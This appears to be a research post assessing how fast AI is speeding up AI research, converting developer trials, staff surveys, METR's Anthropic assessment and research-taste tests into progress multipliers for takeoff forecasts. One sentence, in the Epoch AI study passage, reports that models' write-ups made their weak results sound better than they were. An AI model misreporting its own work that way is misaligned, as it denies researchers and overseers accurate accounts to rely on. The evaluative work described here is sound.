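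The simulated training runs in the August 2026 version of the AI Futures Model are a more direct test, and they did slow takeoff somewhat. In the accompanying update, Lifland and colleagues warn that there may be similar delays they haven't thought of. Halstead allows for such delays in his forecast by assuming a 25% chance that something will make the step from AC to AI that outperforms top experts take at least six months, however high the multipliers are.

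## Checking the assigned multipliers against measured speedups

AI labs now use AI heavily enough for researchers to compare the lower multipliers with real data. Nobody has measured a progress multiplier directly, because that would require two copies of the same lab, one without AI. Existing studies measure how quickly people finish coding tasks, how productive employees think they are, or how fast a lab's models improve. Forecasters must convert each type of result differently before comparing it with AI 2027's multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder (SC).

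### Trials with developers

METR's controlled trials give the lowest estimates. In the first, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The second trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that AI reduced task time by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial and by 4% for the new ones. These reductions correspond to speedups of 1.22 and 1.04, but both confidence intervals include 1, meaning no speedup.

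METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, so the trial missed such tenfold speedups. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken.

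A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), adjusts for the missing developers and tasks using values chosen to favour high speedups, and still estimates a speedup of only about 20%. This estimate is some evidence against a severalfold speedup among these developers, but it relies on assumptions about people and tasks that METR never observed. It also provides little evidence about employees of frontier labs in late 2026, who have stronger models, some of them unreleased.

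Even an accurate measurement of coding uplift would overstate the speedup of research, because coding is only part of the work and experiment compute stays fixed. Under the assumptions in Kwa's example, a coding uplift of 4 makes software progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

### Why self-reports run high

Anthropic's surveys of its own staff give much higher figures, rising from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 in April 2026. The two numbers are not directly comparable because, according to AI Futures Project, the first is the median answer from 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. A few very high answers can raise a geometric mean without changing the median, so part of the increase may come from the change in statistic. The change in sample probably made the increase smaller, because heavy users tend to report larger gains and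 the April poll covered about 130 people.

In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers to find out how much their estimates of AI's effect on their work depend on the wording of the question. The median estimate was that their recent tasks would have taken 3 times as long without AI. When they were asked in three different ways how much more valuable AI had made their work, the medians were between 1.4x and 2x.

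The gap arises partly because people use AI for work they would not otherwise have done. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Measured by time, the week's work went 3.9 times as fast, even if the website had little value.

People also misjudge how long their work takes. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's employees, who know about this result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. They may be overcorrecting, or AI may help less with their work. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

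For similar reasons, METR (2026) concluded in its review of Anthropic's February risk report that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate, which AI Futures Project cited in August 2026, was also far below the staff's answers. He thought AI was making research labour as a whole 1.7 times as fast, which by his rule of thumb would make software progress about 1.3 times as fast.

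### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Evidence from autumn 2026 pointed to a larger effect. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures how fast the company's models are improving rather than how productive its employees feel.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Overall,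 METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI, so outsiders cannot check that estimate.

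Anthropic's private estimate was similar. In August, the company said in a public document that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document had a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic considered more likely to be too high than too low.

Lifland and colleagues conclude from METR's figures that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. This matches counting 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. Because the figure is a speedup of all AI progress, it represents a much larger effect than Greenblatt's 1.7, which is a speedup of labour. If software normally supplies half of progress, a 1.7 times overall speedup requires a progress multiplier of about 2.5. The same method converts METR's 1.3 and 3 to multipliers of 1.5 and 3.8. The conversion assumes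 that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, as it does in the AI Futures Model.

The true multiplier may be higher, because METR compares Anthropic's present pace with its past pace, while AI 2027's definition compares two projects at the same moment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate. Without AI, Anthropic's researchers would therefore make slower progress now than they used to.

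Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires software to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, this takes 4 to 9 times as much research labour, or about 10 times once the harder problems are included. A tenfold increase in labour gives a multiplier of √10, or about 3.2. The correction is larger under Forethought's median settings, where each extra year of software progress halves what the same researchers can achieve. One extra year would therefore raise the multiplier from 2.5 to 5, the value AI 2027 gives the superhuman coder (SC).

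Cotra notes that the tenfold figure is close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimate their uplift from internal models at about 12-fold. This is weak support, because people tend to overestimate their own uplift and Cotra's figure depends on the weights assumed for labour and compute.

The table below converts all these measurements into progress multipliers, using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour. For the Anthropic surveys, the lower figure applies if the answer is a coding uplift, and the higher one if it is a speedup of all research labour.

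| Evidence | What it measures | Reported speedup | Implied progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, late 2025 | Time spent on coding tasks | 1.04–1.22 | 1.01–1.06 |
| Anthropic's staff, September 2025 | Self-reported uplift | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| METR's survey, early 2026 | Self-reported value of work | 1.4–2 | 1.2–1.5 |
| Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | Self-reported uplift | 4 | 1.5–2.1 |
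| Greenblatt, by August 2026 | Research labour | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | All AI progress | About 2, including 1.7 from AI | 2.5 (1.5–3.8) |
| Anthropic's staff, autumn 2026 | Self-reported uplift | 12 | 2.0–3.9 |

Much of the disagreement disappears once reported uplifts are converted to progress multipliers. A reported uplift of 4 implies a multiplier of at most about 2, and the trial that found 1.2 tested earlier tools on people outside the labs, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. The main conflict is between Greenblatt's estimate and METR's assessment, made only a few months apart. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. He also notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by ordinary progress, and that the unreleased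 models make the acceleration much clearer. Forecasters without access to those models were therefore likely to underestimate it.

### Tracking the AI 2027 scenario

AI Futures Project has also compared the scenario's predictions with what has happened since. A pace of 100% means a quantity reached the predicted level on time, and 50% means it took twice as long. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the overall pace at about 65% in February, later revised to 75%. By August, AI Futures Project estimated 70% to 90%, depending on which predictions it included and how it averaged them. At 75%, the 21 months between the scenario's publication and the automation of coding would become 28, which would put the automated coder (AC) in mid-2027.

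The progress multiplier was among the measures furthest behind the scenario, partly because AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of the multiplier at the scenario's start. Suppose the scenario has the multiplier rising from 1.2 to 1.5 in a year, while the true value rises from 1.05 to 1.2. AI's contribution has quadrupled, from 5% to 20%, but its pace is counted as zero because the multiplier has only reached the scenario's starting point. AI Futures Project accepts that the lower start puts reality behind schedule, but considers a percentage pace a less natural measure in this case.

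METR's assessment reversed this result. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that a 1.7-fold speedup from AI was 5 months ahead of the scenario. The scenario was then 19 months old, so on this measure progress had been about 25% faster than predicted. The change came mostly from new information about Anthropic, since the multiplier is unlikely to have risen that much in three months. If the true overall speedup is near METR's low figure of 1.3, much of the apparent lead would disappear.

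The comparison covers only the early part of the scenario's curve. An accurate forecast for 2026 would not show that the multiplier reaches 25 at the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), because the methods that produced the 25 do not depend on AI's effect in 2026.

### Tests of research taste

The multipliers for the SAR and beyond depend on AI being very good at choosing and interpreting experiments, and tests give conflicting results on how close present-day AI is to that. In August, AI Futures Project reported preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research taste tasks with verifiable answers.

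Two studies of whole research projects found much weaker performance. In Owen and Bye (2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI tested whether models could discover a training method as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the models' best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. The models' write-ups made these results sound better than they were.

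Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers and asked the original authors to judge the results. The agents did all of the engineering, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, and a second model with different supporting software failed in similar ways. As *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) notes, the researchers had recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes it harder to explain the outcome away. Two projects are still a very small sample.

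Tests of judgement alone also give mixed results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other humans and 50% for random guessing. With only 92 pairs, the 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. *TastyBench* found that frontier models were poor at predicting which papers would gain citations quickly, but it suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of taste.

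These results could all be correct, because they cover different skills. A task with a verifiable answer usually gives the AI a well-defined question, whereas in a full project the AI has to find a promising question, notice when an approach is failing and judge honestly whether the result matters. This supports ronbodkin's decision to model how well an AI judges real value separately from skills that are easier to check.

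The studies also use different human standards. P-Zero compared AI with experts doing the same tasks, while Epoch AI compared it with a method that had already succeeded. Most human researchers who had never seen that method would probably also fail to match it on the same budget. An AI could therefore have a typical expert's research taste and still achieve only 15% of the gain.

Researchers could settle much of this by running the same model on all the tests and giving human researchers Epoch AI's task with equal compute. If the humans also achieved around 15%, the apparent conflict with P-Zero's result would mostly disappear. If they did far better, the verifiable tasks must leave out something important.

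Anthropic could also have a large speedup even if its AI has weak taste, because people can supply the judgement the AI lacks. The Decoder reports that, according to Anthropic, humans make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. That percentage doesn't measure how much those decisions matter. If they include which projects to pursue, removing the people could slow research a great deal.

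### Which multipliers the data can test

Current measurements can test the multipliers that models assign to AI before it becomes an AC, by showing whether a curve starts in the right place and how quickly it rises. The evidence from Anthropic also sets a rough lower limit for the SC's multiplier, which must be above 2.5 if AI that falls short of an SC already reaches 2.5. Multipliers from 2.5 to 6 fit AI 2027's list of gains. The Anthropic evidence makes those near 2.5 less plausible, although METR's own uncertainty still allows them.

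The same evidence can't distinguish a SAR multiplier of 25 from one of 10. Both are compatible with a multiplier of 2.5 today, and no existing AI has matched the best human researchers' taste across whole projects. For the superintelligent AI researcher and artificial superintelligence, there isn't even a comparable human workforce.

Labs may soon be able to test how far labour can replace experiment compute, an assumption behind the higher values. Doubling labour changes the pace of software progress too little to reveal the elasticity of substitution between the two, but a tenfold increase would make the difference large enough to detect. If both inputs have equal weight, that increase speeds up progress 3.2-fold at an elasticity of 1 and 1.8-fold at 0.5. The lab would need to measure labour uplift independently of the pace of progress. Cotra's figure of 10 can't be used because its derivation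 already assumes an elasticity of 1.

Better surveys would help check the multipliers. METR recommends asking about the value of work instead of its speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work. A lab should also survey the same people each time and report the same statistic, so that a change in the answers reflects a change in AI.

An experiment would be more convincing. METR suggests randomly selecting people to lose their AI tools for a month. A lab could do this with whole teams, which would capture AI's effect on planning and interpretation as well as coding. The result might exaggerate AI's contribution, because a team that suddenly loses its tools has no time to reorganise, but the direction of that bias would at least be known. The other teams would have to stop sharing AI-assisted work with the teams that lost their tools.

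The most useful measurement of research taste is how much experiment compute people and AI each need to reach the same result on new problems. Repeating this measurement with each generation of models would show how quickly taste improves. That rate affects the speed of takeoff more than any other quantity in the AI Futures Model. Trammell's proposed experiment with groups of agents would add evidence about the value of extra workers.

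Outsiders also need the data that Anthropic redacted. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, even in public models. If labs published yearly figures for training compute, experiment compute and research staff, forecasters could separate software progress from growth in these inputs and calculate a multiplier without relying on a company's own estimate.
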